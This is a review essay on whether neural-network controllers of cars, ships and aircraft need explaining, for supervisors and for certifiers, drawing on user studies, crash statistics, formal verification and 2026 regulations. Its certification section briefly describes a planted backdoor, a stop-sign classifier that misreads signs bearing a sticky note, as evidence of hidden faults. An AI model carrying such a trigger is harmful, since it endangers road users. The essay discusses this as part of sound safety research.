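Situation awareness, as usually defined, has three levels: perceiving what is nearby, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. A driver might notice a cyclist (level 1), realise that a parked van is blocking the cyclist's way (level 2), and expect the cyclist to swing out in front of the car (level 3). *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) uses this definition.

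Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. If a car correctly handles 99 in 100 junctions but only 80 in 100 sets of roadworks, its driver should watch much more closely at roadworks. An explanation that simply raises the driver's trust everywhere does not calibrate it. Workload is the mental effort a task takes, and reading an explanation adds to it.

A display can show what the controller has detected and what it intends to do, for example with a box around a pedestrian and a line along the planned path. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "transparency" and uses "explainability" for explaining why the controller chose that path, but many researchers use "transparency" for both. A supervisor can compare a box or a line with the view through the windscreen, but can't check the controller's reasons that way.

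### Seconds on the road, minutes at sea

A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in the two seconds its driver spends reading a message. Braking hard from that speed, at eight metres per second squared, takes about 12 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, a driver who needs one second to react can stop with about four metres to spare, but one who reads the message first will hit the pedestrian.

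A ship at 15 knots covers about 4.6 km in ten minutes. An officer with that much time can spend 30 seconds reading that the controller will turn right to give way to a ferry, and then check the ferry's course on the radar. The officer still has to decide before the ten minutes are up, because ships take far longer than cars to turn or stop. A driver in an emergency would have no time to use such an explanation, even if it were true.

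Drivers have more time if the car warns them early. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology in which an automated car travelling at 100 km/h gave the driver seven seconds' warning to take over before it would reach a collision ahead. The car would travel 194 metres in that time, and hard braking needs about 48 of them. That leaves the driver around five seconds to stop doing something else, look at the road and decide. Two seconds of reading would take more than a third of that time.

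Conflicts between aircraft can fall in between. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) presents a system that tells surrounding aircraft how to avoid a predicted conflict. It issued 93.5% of its instructions at least 35 seconds ahead, to allow time to interpret, accept and carry them out. That is enough time to give a short reason, but probably not to discuss alternatives.

People most want explanations when they have the least time to read them. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of how necessary an explanation was in 1,103 driving clips. It found that people favoured explanations in emergencies and near-crashes, according to *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), which also cites a study in which drivers preferred to hear an explanation just before the car acted rather than afterwards. But the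 people rating clips weren't responsible for controlling a car. A safety driver may want an explanation just as much, but may be better off reading it after the drive.

### How much to show a ship's officer

In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues designed a radar display for people supervising an automatic collision-avoidance system. They reasoned that a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision at all, so they started with its decision and worked backwards:

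1. The first layer shows the planned track for the next three steps, each of six minutes, and whether the ship intends to give way.
2. The second adds the system's analysis, such as which vessels it considers dangerous and where the ship has room to manoeuvre.
3. The third adds the inputs, including every detected vessel and the state of the sensors.

At 15 knots, a ship travels more than eight kilometres during the three steps in the first layer. A similar display in a car would show the next few seconds.

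To test how much information helps, the same team then asked 34 navigators to interpret a collision-avoidance system's output in 16 traffic situations, with four levels of transparency (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, 2024). More information improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. It also offset the effect of complicated traffic on their understanding of the system's reasoning. But when the display included that reasoning, they took longer to work out what the system had decided and planned to do. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore caution developers about using such displays where time is critical.

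This is some of the best evidence that explanations help supervisors, because the participants were navigators and the experiment measured their understanding as well as their workload. But they only had to interpret the system, not take over from it, so the experiment doesn't show whether an officer who understands the system's plan would step in soon enough.

*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) reports less consistent results with another layered display. Nautical students and licensed navigators tested it in a simulator and preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. The layers didn't improve every level of situation awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. One possible reason is that officers who can see where the controller is taking the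 ship feel less need to work out where it should go.

An officer who disagrees with a plan also needs a way to change it. Madsen and Kim (2024) stress in *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping* that alternative decisions must be easy to carry out. If the officer has to take full manual control to make a slightly wider turn, even a good explanation may not lead to a better decision.

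Jose and colleagues compared the system's plan with an alternative. Their planner was a conventional algorithm that adds up several costs for each candidate course and chooses the lowest total. The explanation cites the cost f with the most negative value of

f(chosen course) − f(alternative)

Suppose a ship's controller chooses the course with fewer penalty points. Turning right gets 2 points for collision risk and 6 for leaving the route, while holding course gets 20 for collision risk and none for leaving the route. The ship turns right because 8 is less than 20. The display shows only the difference in collision risk, which favors turning by 18 points, by showing how far apart the ships would pass on each course. This explanation is faithful to the comparison, but it leaves out the 6 points against turning.

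Four experienced deck officers watched videos of four encounters and decided whether to accept each proposed manoeuvre. They rated the explanations as useful and liked having an alternative to compare, but were less sure that they had enough information to decide. The explanations seemed to add to their workload. One officer ignored them in a simple encounter because the planned track was clear enough, while another thought the explanations could speed up reactions in complex traffic.

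In one encounter with several ships, three of the four officers rejected the plan. They wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that would break a collision-avoidance rule. An explanation based only on the planner's costs could not resolve this disagreement, because the planner could not negotiate with other ships. The officers could pause and rewind the videos, so the study can't show whether they would have time to use the explanations at sea.

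Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies selected from 213 search results. They report that unsafe actions by human operators are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, which are also when operators have the least time to read. They propose an interface that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts what it explains and when. Because the review combines many kinds of research, it doesn't provide a single estimate of how much explanations improve safety.

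### Telling a driver how or why

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) describes an early Stanford experiment with spoken messages in a driving simulator. In it, 64 students drove a car that braked automatically for hazards. About one second before the car braked, one group heard how it was about to act ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and a fourth heard nothing.

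Students who heard only how the car would act ran over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard why. Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering. Adding the reason seems to have prevented this. Among students who did not hear how the car would act, hearing why made no difference to how often they ran over the edge.

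The safest group also had the most negative feelings about driving, which Koo and colleagues attribute to having too much to process. The message that drivers like best may therefore not be the safest one. But the groups differed significantly on only one of six driving measures, road-edge excursions. The other measures included collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, so the evidence for safer driving overall is weak.

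"Obstacle ahead" also describes the road, not the controller. The message was useful in this experiment because the researchers had made sure there was an obstacle. If a neural network braked for a shadow it had classified as an obstacle, the driver would get the same message if it were based on the network's detections.

In *What and When to Explain?* (2023), Kim, Yeo and colleagues tested explanations on real roads. Passengers rode in vehicles with mixed-reality displays, which overlay graphics on the real view. The displays showed what the car perceived, what it was attending to, or both, either constantly or only in risky situations. Showing what the car perceived improved passengers' trust, feeling of safety and situation awareness without adding to their mental burden, even though it didn't explain why the car acted as it did. Limiting the display to risky situations could help when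 passengers had too much to take in.

These results suggest that people who want an explanation may often be satisfied to see that the car has detected the pedestrian. That may be enough for a passenger, but a safety driver needs to be more careful because, as with VAD, the planned path may hardly depend on what the car has detected.

### When the car gives no warning

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested windscreen displays in the situation that most concerns a safety driver, where the automation fails without sounding an alarm. They put 48 experienced drivers in a moving simulator. Each driver saw either nothing on the windscreen, boxes around detected objects, the planned path for the next three to five seconds, or both boxes and path.

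Each driver faced six failures, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The display could reveal the failure by showing no box around the hazard or by showing the planned path going straight through it. The driver then had to brake or steer in time.

Boxes raised the drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness by 0.61 points compared with no display, on a scale that went up to 7. Showing the planned path had a larger effect on trust, which rose by 15.5 points with the path alone and by 20.8 points with both. The average trust rating across the experiment was 45.7.

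The drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 events analysed, and the type of display made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.2). Darkness and hidden hazards mattered much more. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so the displays may have helped without the experiment detecting it.

Wang and colleagues argue that the displays help indirectly, because drivers who reported more awareness were more likely to take over in time. This is plausible, but the drivers rated their awareness after each event, and someone who had just avoided a pedestrian would naturally feel more aware than someone who had hit one. The drivers had also practised with a silent failure and then faced six more in one session. On an ordinary commute, where months might pass between failures, they would probably pay less attention to a missing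 box.

### Remote operators and air traffic controllers

A remote operator lacks some information that a driver has, such as the feel of the brakes or the sound of a siren. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways of supervising a ship from shore. A backup operator follows the navigation data and decides when to take over, while a passive operator waits until the system sends a request for help. The backup operator can use a display throughout the voyage, but the passive operator needs a summary that quickly explains the situation.

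Research on mobile robots offers indirect evidence about such summaries. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), operators who saw high-level indicators of the robot's situation reacted faster when switching between levels of autonomy, had a lower workload and trusted their own awareness more. Remote car operators would also benefit from faster switching, but the results may not carry over to them because a car in traffic usually leaves less time to recover from a wrong decision.

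In a simulated sector, air traffic controllers have tested two computer agents that give advice and explain it. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports early findings from this work, which involves the British air traffic service NATS. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides one instruction at a time. The other, Falcon, optimises plans for several aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, both agents highlighted the other aircraft that affected the decision, and Falcon also drew its full plans.

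The highlighting helped the controllers find a fault in Hawk. Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because another behind it might catch up, but the second was only 12 knots faster. At that rate, it would need 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles, the minimum distance that controllers must keep between aircraft at similar heights. The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious.

Falcon gave the controllers more information, but one called it "a lot to interpret". Understanding an agent did not always make the controllers trust it. They became more negative when an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, and they judged some safe behaviour to be poor controlling. They used the explanations to find out where the agents fell short, as people with calibrated trust should. However, Procter and colleagues relied on the comments controllers made as they watched, and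 didn't measure whether the explanations led to better instructions.

### Liking, understanding and safer action

The experiments often seem to disagree because they measured different things. Supervisors can like a display they don't understand, and those who do understand it may still act too late.

| Experiment | Opinions and feelings | Understanding | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van de Merwe and colleagues, 34 navigators | No added workload | Better, but slower when the display gave reasons | Interpreted the system only |
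| Madsen and colleagues, students and navigators | Preferred help with projection | Mixed | Tendency towards passive decisions |
| Jose and colleagues, 4 officers | Positive | Better, by their own account | Accepted 12 of 16 plans, with no comparison group |
| Koo and colleagues, 64 students | Worst with "how" and "why" | Not a main measure | Fewest road-edge excursions with "how" and "why" |
| Kim and colleagues, passengers | More trust | Better awareness | Passengers did not drive |
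| Wang and colleagues, 48 drivers | More trust | Better awareness with boxes, by their own account | No significant difference in takeovers |

Ratings are the easiest results to collect. For example, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, showed simulated driving videos to 270 people online and asked about satisfaction, trust and whether they would use the car. Such a study can help a company choose an explanation that customers accept, but it can't show whether a safety driver would brake sooner.

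Even ratings of trust and preference conflict. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) notes that explanations from automated vehicles had not always made people trust the vehicle more or prefer it. Differences in the timing and content of the explanations may account for some of the conflict, since a short message before the car acts is a different intervention from a long one afterwards.

Evidence also conflicts on whether the benefits of transparency extend to more capable automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments on plant operation. Transparency improved human performance in the two where the automation handled individual components, but the third, where it carried out whole procedures, did not reproduce the benefit. A network that plans a car's entire path is more like the automation in the third experiment, so the benefits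 of transparency in a simple automatic brake may not carry over to it.

Many of these studies also tested explanations that were true by design. Koo and colleagues scripted their messages, Wang and colleagues controlled what their displays showed, and Jose and colleagues took reasons directly from the planner's costs. Hawk and Falcon are not neural networks either. The supervisor of a neural-network controller may receive an explanation that nobody has shown to be faithful, so the results of these experiments are probably optimistic.

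### False reassurance, overload and persuasive reasons

Vague explanations can hide errors that a supervisor needs to know about. In *A transparency paradox?* (2025), Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave 39 people three automated drives of about four minutes in virtual reality. In one drive, the car used general words such as "vehicle" and "traffic sign", which concealed any mistakes in what it had detected. In the other two, it gave specific explanations, which could contain errors such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. One of 22 explanations was wrong in the first of these drives, and 12 of 24 were wrong in the second. The car drove safely every time, and participants rated their feelings from 1 to 7.

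| Explanations | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Wanted to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

People felt as safe with the vague explanations as with the mostly correct ones. But a vague explanation such as "vehicle ahead" would have sounded just as reassuring if the car had been misidentifying half the vehicles on the road. Omeiza and colleagues reasonably question whether passengers, who can't intervene, need to hear about harmless errors. The anxiety shown in the last row is useful for a safety driver, however, because a car that confuses pedestrians with cyclists may soon make an error that matters, and the driver should be ready to take over.

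In Wang and colleagues' experiment, drivers who could see the planned path trusted the system more, even though they rated it after events in which it had failed. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), another simulator study, reports that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less. These results suggest that a display could make a safety driver less watchful by increasing trust, although neither experiment tested that whole sequence.

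Showing supervisors a controller's uncertainty may help them. Omeiza and colleagues cite an experiment in which an animated heartbeat represented the car's uncertainty and helped operators calibrate their trust. In another, a display in the operator's peripheral vision reduced workload and improved takeovers. *When2Talk* (2026) cites evidence that communicating uncertainty helps people judge what a system can do. However, a neural network can assign high confidence to a wrong output, and the display would then show little uncertainty when the supervisor needed a warning.

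Adding information doesn't reliably solve the problem, because it can make what matters harder to notice. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, drivers who saw only boxes rated their awareness 0.45 points higher than those who also saw the planned path, even though the path could reveal a dangerous plan. Jose and colleagues suggest providing explanations on request, which would suit an officer with time to ask. A driver with one second left doesn't have that time, so a car's display has to leave out most reasons in advance.

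A supervisor may also accept a bad decision because it comes with a good reason. The method that Jose and colleagues used could encourage this, since it mentions only a criterion on which the chosen course beats the alternative. If a planner gave too little weight to a shallow channel, its explanation could still be accurate in saying that the course kept further away from a ferry. An officer might find that convincing and miss the more serious danger. CW-Net's online test showed that even a false explanation can change people's opinions of why a car braked.

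Professional experience offers some protection against being persuaded to accept a bad plan by the reason given for it. The air traffic controllers criticised Hawk's choices despite seeing what it had based them on, and three of the four ship's officers rejected a plan that came with a reason. But to measure how often reasons persuade supervisors to accept bad plans, researchers would have to show the same plans to another group without the reasons. The officers who accepted 12 of 16 manoeuvres saw an explanation with every one, so nobody knows how many they would have accepted without explanations.

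## Does safety require that a controller be explainable?

A supervisor judges one manoeuvre at a time, but a certifier has to judge in advance how a controller will behave on millions of trips. Many researchers doubt that certifiers can do this for a controller nobody can explain. Their argument has three steps:

1. Tests cannot cover every rare situation that a controller will meet.
2. Someone who knows the reason for a controller's behaviour can predict what it will do in situations nobody has tested.
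3. Certifiers should therefore approve a controller only if someone can explain it.

The third step follows only if nothing but an explanation can fill the gap that tests leave. Kuznietsov and colleagues came close to this view in 2024, writing that automated driving cannot fully rely on black-box systems because these are "not currently certifiable for safety". *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), published by ITF, an intergovernmental transport organisation, recommends AI systems designed to explain how specific inputs lead to specific decisions.

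### What tests leave out

If test designers describe a traffic scene by ten properties, such as the weather, the light and the road layout, with five options for each, there are almost ten million combinations. At a minute each, one simulator would need more than 18 years to run them all, but a thousand simulators would finish in a week. Testing all these combinations is therefore easier than testing for an eleventh property that nobody listed, such as a sofa in the road. The training data probably lack it too.

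ITF adds that manufacturers may tune their cars to the scenarios an authority publishes, so it advises authorities to keep updating the scenarios and pick them at random. That makes tuning harder, but an authority can still pick only from scenarios that someone has imagined or recorded.

### Whether a good driving record is enough

Public roads produce rare situations that no test designer thought of, so a long record of safe driving might make up for the gaps in testing. Statistics can show how long the record has to be. If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives

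r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the 95% upper bound on the rate. If the true rate were higher, a fleet would have less than a 5% chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, compared automated cars with American drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet has to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death to bring the upper bound on its estimated death rate down to that level. With one death it needs about 435 million miles, and with two about 578 million.

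By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is just short of the 275 million in the calculation, but the calculation applies only if there were no deaths. Waymo does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on them.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. The table compares Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The figures in the first two rows are derived from the reductions Waymo reports.

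| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo had only three serious crashes, but luck cannot explain the difference from the human rate. Even if the expected number over this distance were nine, Waymo's rate would still be about 85% below the human rate.

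These figures show that the fleet has been safer than the average human driver on surface streets in five urban areas with little snow. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than a careful driver's record. The human figures also leave out freeways, so nobody could have learned from this comparison that the cars might drive into a freeway closure, as three did in November.

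A software update weakens the inference further, because the calculation assumes a constant crash rate and a new network may have a different one. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and receives a new network every eight weeks. Each network then drives 32 million miles, and even with no deaths, the upper bound is 9.4 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly nine times the human rate. Waymo's published record combines all its software releases. The company points out that this is normal in research on safety technology, where studies of automatic braking even combine different manufacturers. The combined record is reasonable evidence of how safe the fleet has been so far, but not a reasonable basis for approving the next release.

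A fleet can quickly build a new injury record. At Waymo's rate, 32 million miles would produce about 21 injury crashes, compared with 121 at the human rate. If an update doubled Waymo's rate, engineers would see about 43 over the same distance and notice the change, but only after about 20 additional injury crashes.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and tested its software in each driver's place in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulations like these can test a new release before anyone rides in a car that uses it, but they contain only the kinds of crash that people cause, and a network may cause other kinds.

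Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, using a safety case (a structured argument backed by test results and other evidence) rather than the driving record. An explanation could strengthen that argument. If engineers knew why the old network gave way to pedestrians, and could show that the new one did so for the same reason, the old network's driving record would be better evidence about the new one.

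### Whether a known reason predicts new behaviour

The second step of the argument is strongest when the explanation reveals a fault. If a faithful explanation shows that a network brakes for stopped cars but ignores traffic lights, engineers can predict that it will run a red light at an empty junction, even in a city where it has never driven. Thousands of successful stops in traffic might not reveal that fault.

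Predicting safe behaviour from an explanation is much harder. ITF describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network to recognise stop signs reliably, except when a sign had a yellow sticky note on it, which the network then classified as a speed limit sign. An engineer could examine a thousand of this network's correct stops and correctly explain each one by finding that it had recognised the sign, but none of those explanations would reveal the exception.

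The researchers planted this fault, but a network can also learn exceptions by accident. To rule them out, an engineer would need a complete global explanation, which specialists have not managed to produce even for a network with 432 parameters. A faithful explanation is therefore good evidence that a controller is unsafe when the decision it explains is bad, but only weak evidence that the controller is safe when the decision is good. Certifiers need evidence of safety, so the second step supports the third less well than it seems to.

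Explanations of good decisions can still improve the tests. If a network recognises stop signs mainly by their red colour, engineers know to test it on faded signs and at night.

### Using readable models from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, accepts that high-stakes decisions need explanations but rejects most methods of producing them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation can never match the network completely, because if it did, it could replace the network. If the explanation is right 90% of the time, the user does not know when it is wrong. In an example that ITF reprints, heatmaps for two entirely different classifications of one picture highlight almost the same area.

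Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. When the inputs are named quantities, many models often fit the data about equally well, and some may be simple enough to read. In one of Rudin's examples, a short list of rules about age and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used by American courts. Experts at an ITF meeting agreed that accuracy and explainability need not conflict, and wanted the industry to build explainable models instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards.

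The usual reply is that end-to-end networks drive better. Atakishiyev and colleagues report that the car industry generally sees a "safety-explainability trade-off" between these networks and more readable modular designs. If that trade-off is real, choosing a more readable design could lead to more injuries. Had Waymo's cars crashed 5% more often, there would have been about nine more injury crashes over the distance in the table. A readable controller that crashed that much more often would be worth having only if its explanations helped engineers prevent at least as many injury crashes as it added.

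The evidence from vehicles is inconclusive. The MIT and Motional planner drove almost as well after the team rebuilt its last step around named concepts, but the original planner was not very good. The decision trees that copied a ship-docking network steered worse than the network. Rudin's argument is also strongest for named inputs, which a ship's controller may have. A camera instead provides several million pixels, and nobody has shown that a short list of readable rules can find a pedestrian in them.

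A practical compromise is a modular design that detects objects with a neural network and plans with readable rules. A certifier could then read the rules and concentrate on testing detection, though the design would lose the benefits of training detection and planning together.

### Proof instead of understanding

Engineers can sometimes prove, without knowing how a network works, that it will never do something dangerous. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, the drone version of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Forty-five small networks, which together need less than three megabytes, stand in for its two-gigabyte table of advice.

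Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, the other aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous pieces of advice and nine values for the time until the aircraft are at similar heights.

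A proof about a network can cover all of the infinitely many inputs in a range, which no number of tests could do. For example, the earlier unit sets a car's brake to max(0, a + b − 1). If a is between 0.8 and 1 and b is between 0.9 and 1, then a + b − 1 is between 0.7 and 1, so the unit is always on and the brake is always at least 0.7.

The calculation is harder when a unit can be on for some inputs in the range and off for others, because the program may have to check both cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, so there could be as many as 2³⁰⁰ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that searches for an input that breaks a given rule, and splits a unit into two cases only when it cannot make progress otherwise. The program either finds such an input or rules out every case, which shows that the network obeys the rule for all inputs in the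 range.

Researchers used a verification program to prove that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The program also found a fault in another network. When the aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network was supposed to repeat that advice or advise "clear of conflict", but for some inputs it did neither. The program ran out of time while checking a third rule, which forbids strong turns when the aircraft are far apart in height.

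The proofs are a serious problem for the third step of the argument. They justify more confidence in the network's advice about an aircraft straight ahead than any heatmap or probe would. Producing them did not require anyone to know what any of the 300 units represents. However, each proof covers only the advice at one moment. To show that two aircraft will not collide, engineers also have to model how both will move after the advice.

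Proofs are harder for driving networks than for ACAS Xu, because nobody can write down the range of pixel values that means "a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb". For ACAS Xu, "straight ahead and approaching" is a range of distances, angles and speeds. Without a similar definition for the pedestrian, there is no precise rule to prove.

Verification programs can handle far larger networks than in 2017, but mostly for narrower questions. One task in a 2022 competition for these programs was to check whether small changes to the pixels of a particular picture could change the label given by an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A proof that they cannot is useful against tampering, but it applies only to pictures almost identical to that one.

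Engineers can also verify a simpler program that checks the network's output, without verifying the network itself. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite studies that use formal verification to plan fail-safe manoeuvres. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs about 14 metres to stop if it brakes at eight metres per second squared. A checker could reject any path with less clear road than that, plus a margin for delay, without an explanation of how the network produced the path. But the checker only measures the distance to objects that the car has detected, so if a network misses a pedestrian, the checker could approve a path that hits them.

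### Approving drivers whom nobody can explain

Licensing authorities approve human drivers without an explanation of how their brains make decisions. ITF compares the eye test to checks on a car's sensors, the theory test to simulations, and the practical test to supervised driving on public roads. If a half-hour practical test is enough for a teenager, it may seem inconsistent to require an explanation of how a network that has driven millions of miles makes its decisions.

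Comparing a network's test with a human driving test leaves out how much an examiner already knows about people. A learner who stops at three red lights almost certainly stops because they are red, and will do the same in another town. The examiner can assume this without asking. A network that stops at the same three lights may be responding to the car in front or to the buildings at the junction, so its test results are weaker evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

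Safety does not always require an explanation. A certifier can approve a controller without one if a proof covers the dangerous cases, as it may for a small aircraft network, or if the same version has already driven far enough to show that it is safe. A new camera-based network meets neither condition on the day of its release, so a certifier has to combine simulation, road tests, independent checks and evidence about how the company works. Explanations can add to this evidence, mainly by revealing faults, but they can't justify approval on their own.

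### What authorities required in December 2026

The rules for cars concentrate on keeping records and showing that a vehicle performs well, more than on explaining its decisions. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists the two versions as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation is binding in places that apply it, such as the EU and Japan, while the Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt through their own laws. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

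Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent, careful human driver. They submit a safety case, run a safety management system, and report serious events after the cars go on sale. According to the UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these duties than on fixed pass-fail tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that cars must be able to record safety-relevant data.

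NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency, summarises the draft under six headings, none of which is explaining the network's decisions. Manufacturers could still use such explanations as evidence in a safety case. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the United Kingdom proposed guidance under which a manufacturer should explain how it applies the "competent and careful" standard, which would cover the company's reasoning rather than the network's.

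The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs, come with information that helps users interpret their output, and allow human oversight. Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars, aircraft and marine equipment. Instead, the Act requires the European Commission to take them into account when it makes rules under existing laws for those products. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, in areas such as recruitment and credit, but this right does not cover a car's decision to brake. The EU's approval rules for automated cars cover safety management, traffic scenarios, test results and data from cars in use.

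Aviation comes closest to requiring explanations. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, lists explainability as part of trustworthy AI and wants the level of explanation to be "fit for the safety and operational context". Its second concept paper on machine learning (2024) distinguishes the explanations that engineers, certifiers and investigators need from those that pilots and air traffic controllers need during operation. Applicants should identify who needs an explanation, choose a method that provides it, and record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. For pilots and air traffic controllers, they should also consider how urgent the situation is. A supervisor short of time may be better off without the reasons.

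The guidance is not law. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 in response to the AI Act, and still described them as a proposal in September 2026. Its draft third concept paper, published in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and operations where the human user is remote or absent. If nobody is supervising in real time, explanations would matter mainly before approval and after an incident.

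| Rules | Explaining | Recording and reporting | Showing performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules for automated driving | The manufacturer argues that the system is safe | Data storage in the car, reports of serious events | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver |
| EU approval rules for automated cars | The manufacturer sets out its safety concept | Data from cars in use | Test results for relevant traffic scenarios |
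| EASA guidance and proposals | Explanations suited to the user and the situation | Monitoring in service, data for explaining events later | Evidence that the system works within its stated limits |

Binding rules for autonomous ships are further away. Under a timetable the International Maritime Organization agreed in 2025, a voluntary code was due in May 2026, and a mandatory one would take effect in 2032. The code is goal-based, meaning it sets out what a ship's systems must achieve and lets designers choose how.

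Records can make it possible to explain a decision later, depending on what they contain. An investigator with a log of only speed and braking can see that the car stopped but not why it did. If the company has also kept the sensor data, the exact version of the network and any random seed, the investigator can rerun the decision, erase the cone from the images and see whether the car still brakes. ITF notes that such investigations could expose a company's trade secrets, and suggests that an independent body could carry them out and release only what safety requires.

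The University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir calling the UN regulation "technology neutral", so a readable planner and an opaque network must meet the same performance requirements. That may change as regulators gain experience with opaque designs. The working group responsible for the rules will meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists end-to-end systems on the meeting's agenda.
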